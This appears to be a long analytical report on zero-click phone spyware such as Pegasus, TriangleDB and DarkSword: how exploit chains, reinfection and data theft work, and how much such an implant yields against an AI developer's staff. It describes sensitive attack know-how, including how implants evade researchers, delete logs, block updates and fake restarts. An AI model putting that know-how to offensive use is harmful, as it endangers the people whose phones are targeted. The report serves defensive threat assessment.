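# What a zero-click phone implant yields against a well-defended organization

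## What are a zero-click phone implant and a well-defended organization?

A zero-click phone implant is spyware that an attacker installs on a phone without the owner opening, tapping or approving anything. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Its operators can read messages, track the phone's location and switch on its microphone and cameras, according to KSAT's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026). Journalists and human rights researchers have mostly documented its use against reporters, activists and politicians, people whose own phones held what the attacker wanted. An attacker may also want something that belongs to the owner's employer, and an obvious target is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. What an implant on one employee's phone yields against such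 a company depends on how the phone's protections fail and which protections lie outside the phone.

### From a received message to the whole phone

Modern phones isolate apps from one another. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, every third-party app on an iPhone runs in a "sandbox". The app has its own directory, cannot read other apps' files, and can access anything else only through services the operating system provides. A flaw in a game should therefore expose the game's data but not the owner's mail.

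The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these walls by granting or denying each program's requests for memory and files. Packt's *iOS isolation*, a textbook chapter, places the iPhone's sandbox in an extension of the kernel. An attacker whose code controls the kernel can therefore bypass most of the walls between apps. Encrypted messaging then gives little protection, because the phone has to decrypt a message to display it.

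A few protections survive the implant. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the Secure Page Table Monitor, which Apple designed to keep its guarantees even after an attacker has compromised the kernel. The implant also cannot collect secrets that never reach the phone, which matters more for an employer than for a private person.

Because the protections come in layers, an attacker usually needs an exploit chain, a series of software flaws used one after another. The first flaw is in software that processes incoming data before the owner does anything. Beer and Groß (2022), of Google's Project Zero research team, analysed FORCEDENTRY, an exploit that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, attributed to NSO. The attackers used iMessage to send a PDF with a GIF's file name. It triggered a memory error in the phone's image-decoding software, which gave them a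 foothold inside a sandbox. A second stage escaped the sandbox using only logic bugs, which are mistakes in the rules a program follows and don't involve memory corruption.

Other chains go on to attack the kernel. In *Intellexa’s Predator Exploit Chain*, Frielingsdorf describes one from 2023 for Predator, a rival to Pegasus. It combined flaws in the iPhone's browser engine, its kernel and CoreTrust, which checks whether code carries a valid signature.

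Chains have grown longer as phone security has improved. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the zero-days Google tracked in 2025, which are flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. It counts 15 in mobile operating systems, up from 9 the year before. Part of that rise is an artefact, because several chains contained three or more flaws each and researchers recovered more complete chains than in earlier years. The review also notes that some attackers used a single flaw and settled for less access, for example to one app or service. Such an attacker never reaches the kernel and sees only part of the phone.

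A chain's length makes it expensive and easy to break. Apple puts the cost at millions of dollars and says that blocking one step is often enough to disable the rest. Its researchers tried to rebuild known chains against Memory Integrity Enforcement, a memory protection built into the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, but could not make any of them work, even after substituting new flaws. However, Apple was testing its own product, and the protection addresses memory errors, so it would affect the first stage of FORCEDENTRY but not the second.

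A successful chain ends by loading the implant, which gathers data, sends it over the internet to a server, and in many cases takes instructions from that server. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes DarkSword, a chain of six flaws that loaded different kinds of implants. Attackers delivered it through web pages that the victim had to visit, so it was not strictly zero-click. One implant, GHOSTBLADE, collected and sent off data but did not run continuously. Another, GHOSTSABER, kept checking in with its server for commands. Some implants disappear when the phone restarts, and the attacker then has to infect it again.

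The operator is the person or agency that directs the implant and receives what it collects. Pegasus operators largely use their own equipment. The control interface and storage servers are typically on the client agency's premises, according to the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, in EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026). NSO says the usage records stay there too, as Citizen Lab's John Scott-Railton points out in European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026). Forensic work on a phone can therefore identify the product with some confidence, but CyberScoop notes that investigators rarely determine which customer used it. An employer might learn that Pegasus had infected an employee's phone but never find out which government holds the data.

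### Who builds these tools and who buys them

Private companies, which Google calls commercial surveillance vendors, build much of the phone spyware that researchers find. Two of them are NSO and Intellexa, the maker of Predator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* links Intellexa to at least 15 of the 70 zero-day exploits that Google's threat analysts have documented since 2021. The buyers are mainly states. NSO says it sells only to governments, according to The Times of Israel's *Serbian opposition figure targeted with Israeli-made spyware, research group says*. The US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, citing evidence that foreign governments had used its spyware against journalists, activists and officials. NSO now has American owners and is trying to get off that list, according to Mediafax's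 *Cel puțin 14 persoane din Serbia, vizate de programe de spionaj*. Some states' own espionage services also use exploits, but in 2025, for the first time since Google began counting, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to the vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

These tools spread beyond their first buyer. From November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw separate users of DarkSword in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine, including customers of a Turkish vendor and a suspected Russian espionage group. According to an opinion piece from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, such kits have already reached organized criminals. The piece also predicts that AI will make new flaws cheaper to find, bringing more sellers into the market. That prediction may not hold, and the piece notes that AI also helps defenders audit their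 code. For an AI developer, the spread so far already means that plausible attackers include more than the few states able to build a chain themselves.

### The Serbian infections of 2026

The most recent confirmed cases are from Serbia. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2 September 2026) reports on the iPhone of a member of the country's student protest movement. The owner had received an Apple Threat Notification, which Apple sends when it has strong grounds to think that commercial spyware has targeted someone. The researchers found high-confidence indicators of Pegasus from December 2025 to January 2026 and concluded that the operator had used a zero-click iMessage exploit. They did not rule out further infections of the same phone.

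Citizen Lab also believes that Apple had patched the flaw as of iOS 18.4.1. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*, Apple released that version in April 2025, about eight months before the infection. If both dates are right, the phone was probably running old software. The case is good evidence that Pegasus was working and in use at the turn of 2026, but not that it could defeat a fully updated iPhone. An employer that enforces updates would probably have closed this route. Prompt updating doesn't prevent every attack, though, because DarkSword's users exploited several flaws for which Apple had not yet issued patches.

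The student was one of at least 14 people in Serbia whom the SHARE Foundation counted as targets in 2026. Twelve of them came forward with Apple warnings, and forensic analysis had confirmed Pegasus on one of their phones. SHARE advises treating the other 11 phones as presumed infected. The remaining two people had NoviSpy on their phones, an Android program that someone must install with the phone in hand. Police had earlier confiscated one of those two phones during questioning. Some news reports describe all 14 phones as infected, which goes further than SHARE's breakdown. Mediafax reports that Apple's August warnings went to people in 110 countries, so the Serbian group is a small part of all suspected targets.

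A second Pegasus finding followed on 19 October. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concludes with high confidence that at some point in 2026 Pegasus infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Телефон ректора Белградского университета, одного из лидеров протестов в Сербии, взломали израильской*, this was also a zero-click attack. Rade Bajić, a former prosecutor who had worked on a corruption case involving senior officials, received an Apple warning in August, but neither he nor Citizen Lab could establish whether anyone had broken into his phone.

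Shortly before the news broke, a pro-government tabloid published what it presented as audio of Đokić discussing his political ambitions. The Times of Israel notes that nobody explained where the recording came from, so there is no proof that it came from Pegasus. Nobody has shown who operated Pegasus, either. Serbian officials have denied such surveillance in the past.

### The employer's side

Organizations can be more or less well defended. In this report, a well-defended organization has central sign-in, hardware security keys, managed devices, tightly restricted access to its most valuable systems, and monitoring.

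With central sign-in, employees reach their mail, documents, code and internal tools through a single identity service. That service applies the same rules to every request, and administrators can suspend a person's access from one place. Employees sign in with a hardware security key, a separate device that holds a cryptographic key and does not release it. The device answers a fresh challenge each time, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer or read a code off a screen. Sign-in still leaves other secrets on the phone or laptop, and some of them are useful to an attacker.

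The employer also configures the computers and phones that may connect, checks that they run current software, and blocks devices it does not recognize, even when the user has the right password. These checks may miss an implant that controls a phone's kernel, because management software on the phone gets its information from the kernel. Many organizations, including some that are otherwise strict, also make exceptions for phones, such as letting staff read work mail and chat on a personal device.

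Most employees of a well-defended organization cannot reach its most valuable systems. The few who can must use designated computers, sometimes with a colleague's approval for each session, and the network limits how much data can leave. A security team checks records of sign-ins, file access and data transfers for unusual activity. Those records are stored on the employer's servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that two of the DarkSword implants contained code to delete crash logs from the phone, which makes the phone harder to investigate but does not affect the employer's records.

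A frontier AI developer uses these defences to protect several different things:

- Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds them can run the model, without the developer's consent or its safeguards. They are very large files that live on servers, and nobody has a reason to keep a copy on a phone.
- Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how the developer trains and improves its models. Some of this fits in a sentence, so it travels in meetings and chats as well as in documents.
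- Source code, for training and running the models and for the products built on them.
- Plans, such as release dates, research priorities, hardware purchases and negotiations with governments or investors.
- Customer data, including whatever users and businesses type or upload.
- The staff themselves, whose safety and private lives matter in their own right, and whom an attacker might try to recruit or blackmail.

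Spies already try to steal this kind of property from technology companies. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign that targeted victims' intellectual property, potentially including source code and internal development documents. They attribute the campaign to espionage operators linked to China.

Controlling one person's phone does not give an attacker control of the employer's systems. Citizen Lab says that Pegasus lets an attacker do anything the phone's owner can do, so if the owner can open work mail on the phone, the attacker can too. If the owner cannot reach the servers that store model weights from the phone, the implant alone does not give the attacker access, because those servers run their own checks and a compromised phone kernel has no authority over them. Those checks do not protect what colleagues say near the phone's microphone or write in messages the owner can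 read on it, so the attacker can collect both.

In 2025, just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Charrier and colleagues attributed to state espionage groups targeted security appliances and edge devices, which sit at the boundary of an organization's network. Surveillance vendors continued to focus on phones and browsers. These figures cover only detected exploits, and Google thinks its count for edge devices is too low.

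A smaller example comes from Belgrade, where police searched the rector's offices on 31 March 2026 and, according to The Insider, took away computers and servers. Nobody has tied that search to the Pegasus operator. The rector's phone and the university's machines were separate targets that required different methods.

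## How does an implant keep working if a restart removes it?

Several of the iPhone implants that researchers have analysed since 2021 are non-persistent, meaning they exist only in the phone's working memory and are lost when the phone restarts. Their operators rely on reinfection, running the exploit chain again after a restart. They can repeat a zero-click chain for as long as the phone still has the flaws that the chain exploits.

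### Why phones are hard to infect permanently

Malicious software on a computer often survives a restart by adding itself to the programs that start automatically. This is difficult on an iPhone, which checks its software every time it starts. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the processor first runs the Boot ROM, a small program that Apple builds into the chip and nobody can change after manufacture. The Boot ROM uses an Apple public key to check the signature on the next program, iBoot. Only Apple can produce a valid signature, and the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the software. iBoot then checks the kernel the same way before running it. If a check fails, the phone does not finish starting, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

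An attacker who controls the kernel can change the copy of the operating system running in memory, but a changed copy in storage would fail its signature check at the next start. After a restart, the phone loads Apple's version, and the attacker has to break in again.

Earlier commercial spyware survived restarts by leaving code in storage that attacked the phone again after it started. Lookout's *Technical Analysis of Pegasus Spyware* describes how Pegasus did this in 2016. Pegasus replaced one of the phone's background programs with a different program that also had a valid signature, and used it to load an exploit. The exploit broke into the kernel again each time the phone started, so the operator did not have to send another message. Apple patched the flaws in August 2016, ten days after Lookout and Citizen Lab reported them.

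Predator used a different method in 2021. iPhone owners can set up "automations", actions the phone carries out when triggered by an event such as opening an app. According to Citizen Lab's *Pegasus vs. Predator* (2021), the spyware added an automation that ran when the owner opened any of a long list of common apps. The automation fetched code from the operator's server, which presumably exploited the phone again. Predator also switched off the notifications that would normally have appeared. iVerify, a phone security company, points out that Predator's program files were in a temporary folder that the phone clears at every restart. A restart therefore removed the spyware but not the automation. This left evidence for investigators, and Citizen Lab could see the automation listed on one victim's phone.

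Other iPhone spyware from the same period left nothing behind to restart it. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) found signs that Pegasus no longer survived restarts on iPhones. In their 2023 conference talk, *Sweet QuaDreams or Nightmare before Christmas?*, Marczak and Fossaceca reported finding no way for an implant from another vendor, QuaDream, to survive a restart.

Android is a partial exception. Citizen Lab found no mechanism for surviving a restart in the Android version of Predator in 2021, but its maker, Intellexa, was offering one to customers by April 2022. Gentile, Malhotra and Ventura, of the research group Cisco Talos, learned this from leaked sales proposals, which listed it as a paid extra. As of 2023, they knew of no published description of how it worked. They say the implant did not survive a factory reset.

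### The life of TriangleDB

The security company Kaspersky has given the fullest public account of a non-persistent implant, which it found on phones connected to its own office network. Kaspersky (2023) named the campaign Operation Triangulation and later called the implant TriangleDB. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, lists the attackers as unidentified in its catalogue of attack techniques.

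An attack began with an iMessage that triggered no alert on the phone. Its attachment contained an exploit that silently opened a web page, which ran a screening program. The program tested how the browser handled certain calculations and which features it supported. It also drew a yellow triangle on a pink background and calculated a checksum of the image, because small differences in how devices draw can help tell them apart. It then sent the results to the attackers' server and waited for a possible next stage.

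A second screening program ran just before the implant arrived. It listed the phone's installed apps and running programs, and collected its phone number and Apple ID. It also looked for signs of a jailbreak, a modification security researchers often use to remove Apple's restrictions. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers wanted to avoid sending their exploits and implant to a researcher's device. A phone that an employer sets up to catch spyware might therefore record the start of an attack but never receive the implant.

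The second screening program also began to remove evidence. It deleted crash logs that the exploits might have caused and searched several of the phone's databases for traces of the original message. To recognize those traces, it carried a list, in scrambled form, of 40 Apple IDs that the attackers used to send messages. Kaspersky unscrambled most of them.

The server sent TriangleDB only after that, and the attackers loaded it into memory after using a kernel flaw to take control of the phone. Activity on several phones suggests that a compromise took between one and three minutes. The implant then contacted its server at regular intervals and waited for commands. The first commands Kaspersky saw retrieved more log files that might reveal the attack, and the attackers then deleted those files from the phone. The attackers could also send modules for particular tasks, and these ran from memory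 too.

TriangleDB's regular reports included whether the phone downloaded and installed updates automatically. Kaspersky does not explain why the attackers collected this, but an update restarts the phone and may fix the flaw they need to reinfect it. Kaspersky also found malicious code that changed a settings file to block updates. Owners who tried to install one saw an ordinary-looking error message.

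Restarting the phone removed the implant, so the attackers had to send a new message and run the whole infection chain again to regain access. If nobody restarted the phone, the implant removed itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended the period. They could also stop it at any time. The 30-day limit may have served to remove the implant from phones that the attackers had lost contact with or no longer cared about.

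The campaign lasted for years even though every restart removed the implant. The oldest traces Kaspersky found were from 2019, and the attacks were still going on when it published its first report in June 2023. Judging by records from several phones, the attackers reinfected them after restarts. Kaspersky thought that TriangleDB was non-persistent "most likely due to the limitations of the OS". The attackers may have had little choice, although non-persistence also has advantages for them.

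### What reinfection costs the operator

The main advantage of running only in memory is that the implant leaves no program file in the phone's storage. Amnesty International says investigators who want a copy of Pegasus would have to break Apple's protections themselves and extract it from memory before the phone restarts. An owner who restarts a phone because it seems suspicious may destroy the only copy of the implant.

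Loading each stage from a server also makes it harder to recover a whole attack. In 2021 analysts found the FORCEDENTRY exploit in a phone backup, but the exploit had fetched its next stage from a server they could no longer reach. They could study how the attackers got in, but not the program installed afterwards.

Every reinfection sends a valuable exploit chain to the phone again, which gives investigators another chance to capture it. By then the owner may have become suspicious, and a security team may be recording the phone's network traffic. Kaspersky spent about half a year collecting as many parts of the Triangulation chain as it could. Despite the screening and the deleted logs, it eventually recovered the full exploit chain, the implant and its modules, and shared technical information with Apple. Kaspersky does not say how much the repeated infections helped.

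Reinfection can also fail. Amnesty International examined the iPhone of a Rwandan activist whom Pegasus operators attacked repeatedly in 2021. It found no evidence that an attack on 17 May had worked, but attacks on 18 and 23 June succeeded. On 23 June, message-handling programs crashed twice, about five minutes apart, before the attackers got in. The phone also contained 48 attachment files from the attack and system log entries for Pegasus processes on 11 dates between 31 January and 24 June.

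The same logs give a rough idea of how quickly an operator can return. An iPhone numbers programs as it starts them, and the count begins again after a restart. On 18 June, the logs listed a Pegasus process numbered 4427 at 08:13 and others numbered between 1165 and 1169 at 15:31. Most likely, the phone restarted and the operator reinfected it during those seven hours. Amnesty International does not make this inference itself, and other operators may be faster or slower.

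The operator may not have to pay for each new attempt. Gentile and colleagues cite a 2021 proposal in which Intellexa offered 20 concurrent infections for €13.6 million (€680,000 each), including equipment and a year of support. If the licence counted only simultaneous infections, as the wording suggests, the operator could reinfect a phone after a restart at no extra charge, but would again risk exposing the exploit chain. Intellexa's offer was for one-click attacks, so zero-click prices may differ.

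A patch stops reinfection only if it fixes a flaw that the attack exploits. Amnesty International found that attackers had repeatedly compromised one journalist's iPhone between February and April 2021, across several versions of iOS. At the time of the latest attack, the phone was two small updates behind, but those updates fixed only flaws in the browser engine, so they would probably not have stopped an attack that arrived through iMessage.

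Vendors can also replace a chain after losing it. Google patched an Android chain that Intellexa used in November 2021, and by May 2022 Intellexa was supplying a new customer with a working replacement. Gentile and colleagues therefore estimate that the replacement took six months at most. They add that some exploit sellers work by subscription and supply a new chain when a patch breaks the old one, so the seller bears much of the cost. For a vendor with such a contract, losing a chain may be only a temporary setback, although patched phones remain safe from the old chain.

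### Faking a restart

An implant might not need to reinfect the phone if it could make the owner believe the phone had restarted. Jamf Threat Labs' *Persistence without “persistence”* (2022) demonstrates this with a technique called NoReboot. The Record's *Threat actors can simulate iPhone reboots* attributes the work to the security company ZecOps.

When the owner tries to turn the phone off, NoReboot intercepts the request and disables the screen, sounds and vibration. The phone looks off but stays connected to the internet, and the researchers could still use its microphone and camera. When the owner tries to turn it back on, the Apple logo appears and the phone restarts its ordinary programs. The kernel never stops running, so the attacker's changes to it remain in place. The technique requires control of the phone beforehand, so it could only prolong an existing infection.

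NoReboot works less well against a forced restart. To force a restart, the owner presses a sequence of buttons and holds the last one until the Apple logo appears. The phone handles this at a much lower level than an ordinary restart, and the researchers found no easy way to intercept it. They warned that an implant could show the logo a few seconds early, so that the owner lets go of the button too soon. A forced restart is therefore more trustworthy than an ordinary one, but it is not a guarantee, and it can lose unsaved data.

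When Marczak and Fossaceca gave their talk in 2023, no real spyware was known to use NoReboot, and they described the technique as theoretical. Kaspersky's evidence also suggests that real restarts did remove TriangleDB, since the attackers had to infect phones again afterwards.

### How much a restart helps

Restarting a phone interrupts live collection, the recording of speech, images and movements while the implant runs. The size of the interruption depends on how often the owner restarts the phone and how long the operator takes to reinfect it. If every reinfection succeeds, the share of time for which the implant runs is:

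share of time = 1 − (reinfection delay ÷ time between restarts)

Suppose reinfection takes 12 hours. If the owner restarts the phone every night, the implant runs for 12 hours out of every 24, or 50% of the time, and the operator has to reinfect the phone about 30 times a month. If the owner restarts it once a week, the implant runs for 156 hours out of every 168, or about 93% of the time, with about four reinfections a month. The table also includes an operator who needs only one hour.

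| Restart schedule (illustrative) | Live collection, 12-hour delay | Live collection, 1-hour delay | Reinfections per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | 50% | 96% | About 30 |
| Once a week | 93% | 99% | About 4 |

The delay between a restart and reinfection matters a lot, and the operator has some control over it. The Triangulation attacks took only minutes, so most of any delay would be the time the operator took to notice that the implant was gone and decide to send another message. The loss is easy to notice if the implant normally reports at regular intervals. If the operator responds within an hour, a nightly restart hardly reduces live collection, but it still forces the operator to use the exploit chain about 30 times a month.

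The time of the restart also matters. With a 12-hour delay, a restart at 8 a.m. would keep the implant off the phone until 8 p.m., through a normal working day. A restart at 8 p.m. would protect the evening and night, but the implant would be back before the first meeting. With either schedule, the implant is on the phone 50% of the time, but an employer worried about the phone picking up office conversations would much prefer the morning restart. An operator who noticed the pattern could send the next message sooner.

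Restarting a phone, however often, does not undo the theft of data that the operator has already copied. Attackers using DarkSword could copy a phone's stored data within minutes, so they may have its messages and files long before the first nightly restart. Restarting also does not change any passwords the implant has collected.

A restart does not fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Kaspersky said that a phone infected in the Triangulation campaign could be reinfected after a restart, partly because the attackers had blocked updates. It recommended a factory reset followed immediately by a system update. If the owner resets the phone but delays the update, the attacker can use the same exploit chain again.

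## What can it copy from the phone's storage?

An implant that controls the kernel can copy almost any file that the phone can open at that moment. These files often include years of messages, photos and notes from before the infection. How much an attacker learns about the owner's employer depends mainly on how much work material the owner keeps on the phone.

### Why end-to-end encryption doesn't help

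WhatsApp and iMessage use end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone encrypts each message so that only the participants' devices can decrypt it. Anyone who intercepts the message on the way sees scrambled data, and so does the company that runs the service.

After a messaging app decrypts a message, it keeps the conversation in a database on the recipient's phone so the owner can scroll back and search. An implant that copies this database gets readable messages without breaking the encryption that protected them in transit.

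Some apps, such as Signal, also encrypt their database and keep its key in the keychain, the iPhone's encrypted store for passwords and keys. The database file can't be read without that key. But the app needs the key whenever the owner opens a chat, so an implant that controls the kernel could in principle take the key too, or read the messages from memory while the app displays them. The extra encryption may still defeat a simple tool that only copies files from a fixed list.

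An attacker who infects one phone can read the group chats stored on it, including what the other members wrote. If 40 researchers share an encrypted chat, infecting one of their phones exposes messages from all 40, as far back as that phone's copy goes, even if the other 39 keep their phones up to date.

### What Triangulation's modules collected

Kaspersky found that the attackers behind Operation Triangulation had written separate TriangleDB modules to collect SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram messages. Kaspersky says many iPhone apps keep their data in SQLite, a widely used database format. The attackers built the modules from the same code and gave each one a different query, a request for particular entries in a database.

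Another module collected app usage records, which can show when someone starts work, which chat service they prefer and roughly when they sleep.

The attackers also had a module for the photo library's database, which holds information the phone generates by analyzing each picture. Part of the query that Kaspersky published retrieves any record of a detected face, along with the person's estimated age, gender and name. Names could help an attacker identify the owner's relatives and close colleagues, although Kaspersky doesn't say what these attackers did with them.

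For an employer, the most worrying data this module collected was text that the phone had already recognized in images. Phones do this so that owners can find a picture by searching for a word in it. Engineers often photograph a whiteboard after a meeting, or a screen when something goes wrong. An attacker with the recognized text could search thousands of pictures for a project's name without opening any of them.

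Text is also much quicker to send. Suppose a phone holds 10,000 photos of 2.5 megabytes each, and the recognized text averages 2 kilobytes per photo. At 20 megabits per second, the photos (25 gigabytes) would take almost three hours to upload, while the text (20 megabytes) would take about eight seconds. Most photos contain little or no text, so the difference would usually be larger.

Text recognition is less accurate on hurried handwriting and equations, and it doesn't capture what a diagram shows. But an attacker may need only a few recognized words to choose which photo to fetch, and TriangleDB could also retrieve whole files.

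The database modules Kaspersky found contained separate code for iOS versions before 8.0, which were in wide use before 2015, so the attackers had probably been collecting data from phone databases for years before the discovery.

### How DarkSword reached its victims

Google, Lookout and iVerify disclosed DarkSword on 18 March 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the exploit chain worked on iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. The version that a suspected Russian espionage group deployed in Ukraine supported only iOS 18.4 to 18.6.

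All the campaigns Google described used websites. In Saudi Arabia, attackers set up a site that imitated Snapchat and sent visitors on to a real Snapchat page to hide the attack. In Ukraine, attackers added hidden code to legitimate sites. Lookout's *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026) identifies two of these sites as those of a news agency covering the Donbas region and an administrative appeals court.

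Lookout calls attacks through legitimate sites "almost (if not technically) zero-click" because the victim may already visit them regularly. iVerify's Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki call DarkSword a one-click kit in *Inside DarkSword*. Training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have helped in Ukraine, where the addresses were genuine. For stored data, the method of entry matters less than the access gained. DarkSword gave its users control of the kernel, and an attacker who gained the same control through iMessage could copy the same files.

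In the Ukrainian attack, the server sent exploits to any vulnerable iPhone with an internet address in Ukraine, according to Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki. An attacker could therefore copy an employee's work data without ever having heard of the employer, and only later notice that the files were valuable.

Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki estimated that 14.2% of iPhone users, or about 221 million devices, were running versions that the Ukrainian kit could attack, though they were not necessarily infected. An Apple spokesperson said the exploits targeted out-of-date software, according to ETV Bharat's *iPhone Spyware 'Darksword' Found On Ukrainian Websites* (2026). That was true by March, when Apple had patched all six flaws, but not during the earlier zero-day attacks.

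### What DarkSword's payloads took

Google identified three payloads, the programs that DarkSword ran once it controlled a phone. They differed in how much choice they gave the operator.

| Payload | Where attackers used it | How it worked | Stored data it could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOSTKNIFE | Saudi Arabia | Ran a module for each type of data and accepted new settings from its server | Signed-in accounts, messages, browser data, location history |
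| GHOSTSABER | Turkey and Malaysia | Checked in with its server for commands | Lists of accounts and apps, photo thumbnails from a chosen period, chosen files, all the files of a chosen app, results of database queries |
| GHOSTBLADE | Ukraine | Copied a fixed range of data, sent it off and stopped | Messages, contacts, call logs, calendar, notes, mail indexes, iCloud Drive files, browsing history, screenshots, health data, cryptocurrency wallets and more |

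GHOSTKNIFE could also record sound, and GHOSTBLADE also took the keychain. In GHOSTSABER, Google found commands for recording sound and reporting location, but not the code to carry them out. Google suspects the operator could download another module to run them.

Lookout found that users of the Ukrainian version of DarkSword collected and sent off a phone's data "within seconds or at most minutes". The code that Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki published started several collection programs, paused for five seconds to let them finish, and then began the main upload. How long the upload took depended on how much data the phone held. The program then deleted its temporary files and ended. Even a security team that responded to an alert within an hour would be too late to stop the data from being sent.

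Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki tested the kit on their own phones. Attacks from the original server were unreliable and often crashed the phones, so the researchers hosted a copy of the exploits themselves and infected two iPhones running iOS 18.6.2. Their tests and code analysis show what the payload was built to take, but not what the attackers obtained from any particular victim. None of the three research teams published a victim's stolen files.

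The range of apps GHOSTBLADE targeted suggests that its developers had no particular kind of victim in mind. It copied WhatsApp and Telegram databases and also searched for dozens of cryptocurrency apps. In CyberScoop's *Second iOS exploit kit now in use by suspected Russian hackers*, Rocky Cole of iVerify said the kit would suit "pattern of life" analysis, which means working out someone's routine. He also said a commercial spyware vendor might have built it without a specific target audience.

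GHOSTBLADE would have missed some of what an employer cares about. The file list that Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki published includes two index files from Apple's Mail app but nothing from workplace chat apps. Google also lists mail indexes, whereas Lookout lists emails without saying whether that means full messages. An index normally holds senders, dates and subject lines, which can reveal that a company is negotiating with a supplier but perhaps not at what price. Google also lists photo metadata, hidden photos and screenshots, while Lookout lists photos without giving more detail. Screenshots alone could matter a great deal if staff use them to share work documents.

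These gaps shouldn't reassure an employer much. GHOSTSABER's operator could get all the files of any installed app they named, and a workplace chat app would be an obvious choice. Adding apps to a fixed list isn't hard either. DarkSword's developers wrote the whole kit in JavaScript, a common programming language, and Lookout thinks somebody used an AI language model to write at least some of the implant's code.

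A later variant gave its operators more choice over what to copy. iVerify found it on a bank employee's iPhone in August 2026 and named it P7 DarkSword (Schwarzenbach, 2026, *Gefahr für iPhones*). By default, P7 contacts its server every 15 seconds for instructions. Digital Trends' *DarkSword returns with a nastier trick* reports that attackers can browse a phone's files and pick what to take while they are connected. IT之家's *iPhone 间谍软件 P7 DarkSword 曝光* adds that P7 can upload photos, Apple Notes databases and files from inside other apps' sandboxes. An operator who realized that a phone belonged to an AI researcher could start with the notes and work apps.

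Infobae's *Encuentran nuevo software espía en iPhone* (2026) cautions that these capabilities in the code don't prove the attackers took all of this data from the phone that iVerify examined. The phone's owner worked for a bank, but nobody has shown that the attackers wanted the bank's data. P7 also includes functions for stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Infobae also reports that, according to Apple, DarkSword began as expensive mercenary spyware and reached ordinary criminals through a leak. Schwarzenbach says P7 uses no new flaws, so Apple's existing updates should block it, but Digital Trends notes that iVerify had not confirmed this.

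### What the implant can't copy

Even an implant that controls the kernel can copy only data stored on the phone in a form the phone can read. This excludes several kinds of work data.

The first obstacle is file encryption on a locked phone. On an iPhone, each app's developer can choose when the phone may decrypt the app's files. Under the strictest setting, the phone discards the decryption key shortly after the owner locks it and recovers the key only when the owner unlocks it again. Under the usual setting, the key is available from the first time the owner enters the passcode after a restart until the next restart, even while the phone is locked. Messaging apps generally need this looser setting so that they can save messages that arrive while the phone is locked.

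Copying the encrypted files to crack them elsewhere doesn't work well, because the keys depend partly on a secret inside the phone's chip. The attacker normally has to let the phone decrypt the files.

This protection is weakest against an attack like DarkSword, which begins while the owner is reading a web page. The phone is unlocked then, so files under either setting are readable. A zero-click message could arrive at 3 a.m., while the phone is locked. An implant that kept running could probably copy messages and photos immediately, but it would have to wait until the owner unlocked the phone in the morning to copy the strictly protected files. A program like GHOSTBLADE, which ran once and stopped, would miss those files if it arrived at night.

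After a phone restarts, an implant can copy much less from it until the owner enters the passcode. Most personal files stay encrypted until then under either setting, so an operator who reinfected the phone would still have to wait to read them.

Deleted messages are a second gap. If a team sets its chats to erase messages after a week, an attacker who copies the database once gets about a week of conversation instead of several years. But some apps keep deleted items in a recovery folder for a while, and a database may mark the space as free without overwriting the old text. Copying the whole database file, as GHOSTBLADE did, may therefore recover some deleted messages. A query like those in Triangulation's modules would normally return only messages that the app still lists.

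Deletion also protects messages only if it happens on the infected phone. If a colleague has saved the messages or photographed the screen, an attacker who infects that colleague's phone can copy them. An implant that keeps running can collect each new message before the app erases it, so a one-week limit protects only messages erased before the infection began.

The implant also can't copy a document that the employee has only opened on a work computer, because the phone never had it. At a well-defended AI developer, this should include the model weights, most source code and many internal research papers. Fragments can still reach the phone. A calendar entry may contain the title of a confidential project, a notification may show the first lines of a comment, and a colleague may paste a paragraph into a chat to ask about it. Such fragments are almost useless to someone trying to steal the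 weights, but a single one may reveal an algorithmic secret.

Many cloud storage apps show the owner a complete list of files but download a file only when the owner opens it. The implant can copy the downloaded files and often the list of names, which may itself be revealing. GHOSTBLADE, for example, collected iCloud Drive files. To get the remaining files, an attacker has to request them from the cloud service, either through the phone or with a stolen session token, the piece of data that keeps the owner signed in. The service can block or record these requests, but not the copying of files already on the phone.

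### Does a separate work area help?

Many employers let staff use one phone for private life and work, and separate the two with software. On Android, the work apps run in a "work profile" with its own storage. On an employee's own iPhone, the employer can manage the work apps and accounts and keep their data on a separate encrypted part of the storage. A private app can't open the work files, and the employer can erase the work data without deleting personal data such as family photos.

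The phone's operating system keeps work and private data apart, so an attacker who controls the kernel threatens this separation as much as the one between ordinary apps. While the work area is open, the phone must be able to decrypt the files in it, and the implant can exploit this as it does with private files. Lookout says that an attacker with DarkSword has "essentially unfettered access" and could do serious damage to both the work and private sides of a victim's digital life, and that such attacks bypass the data isolation in modern mobile operating systems.

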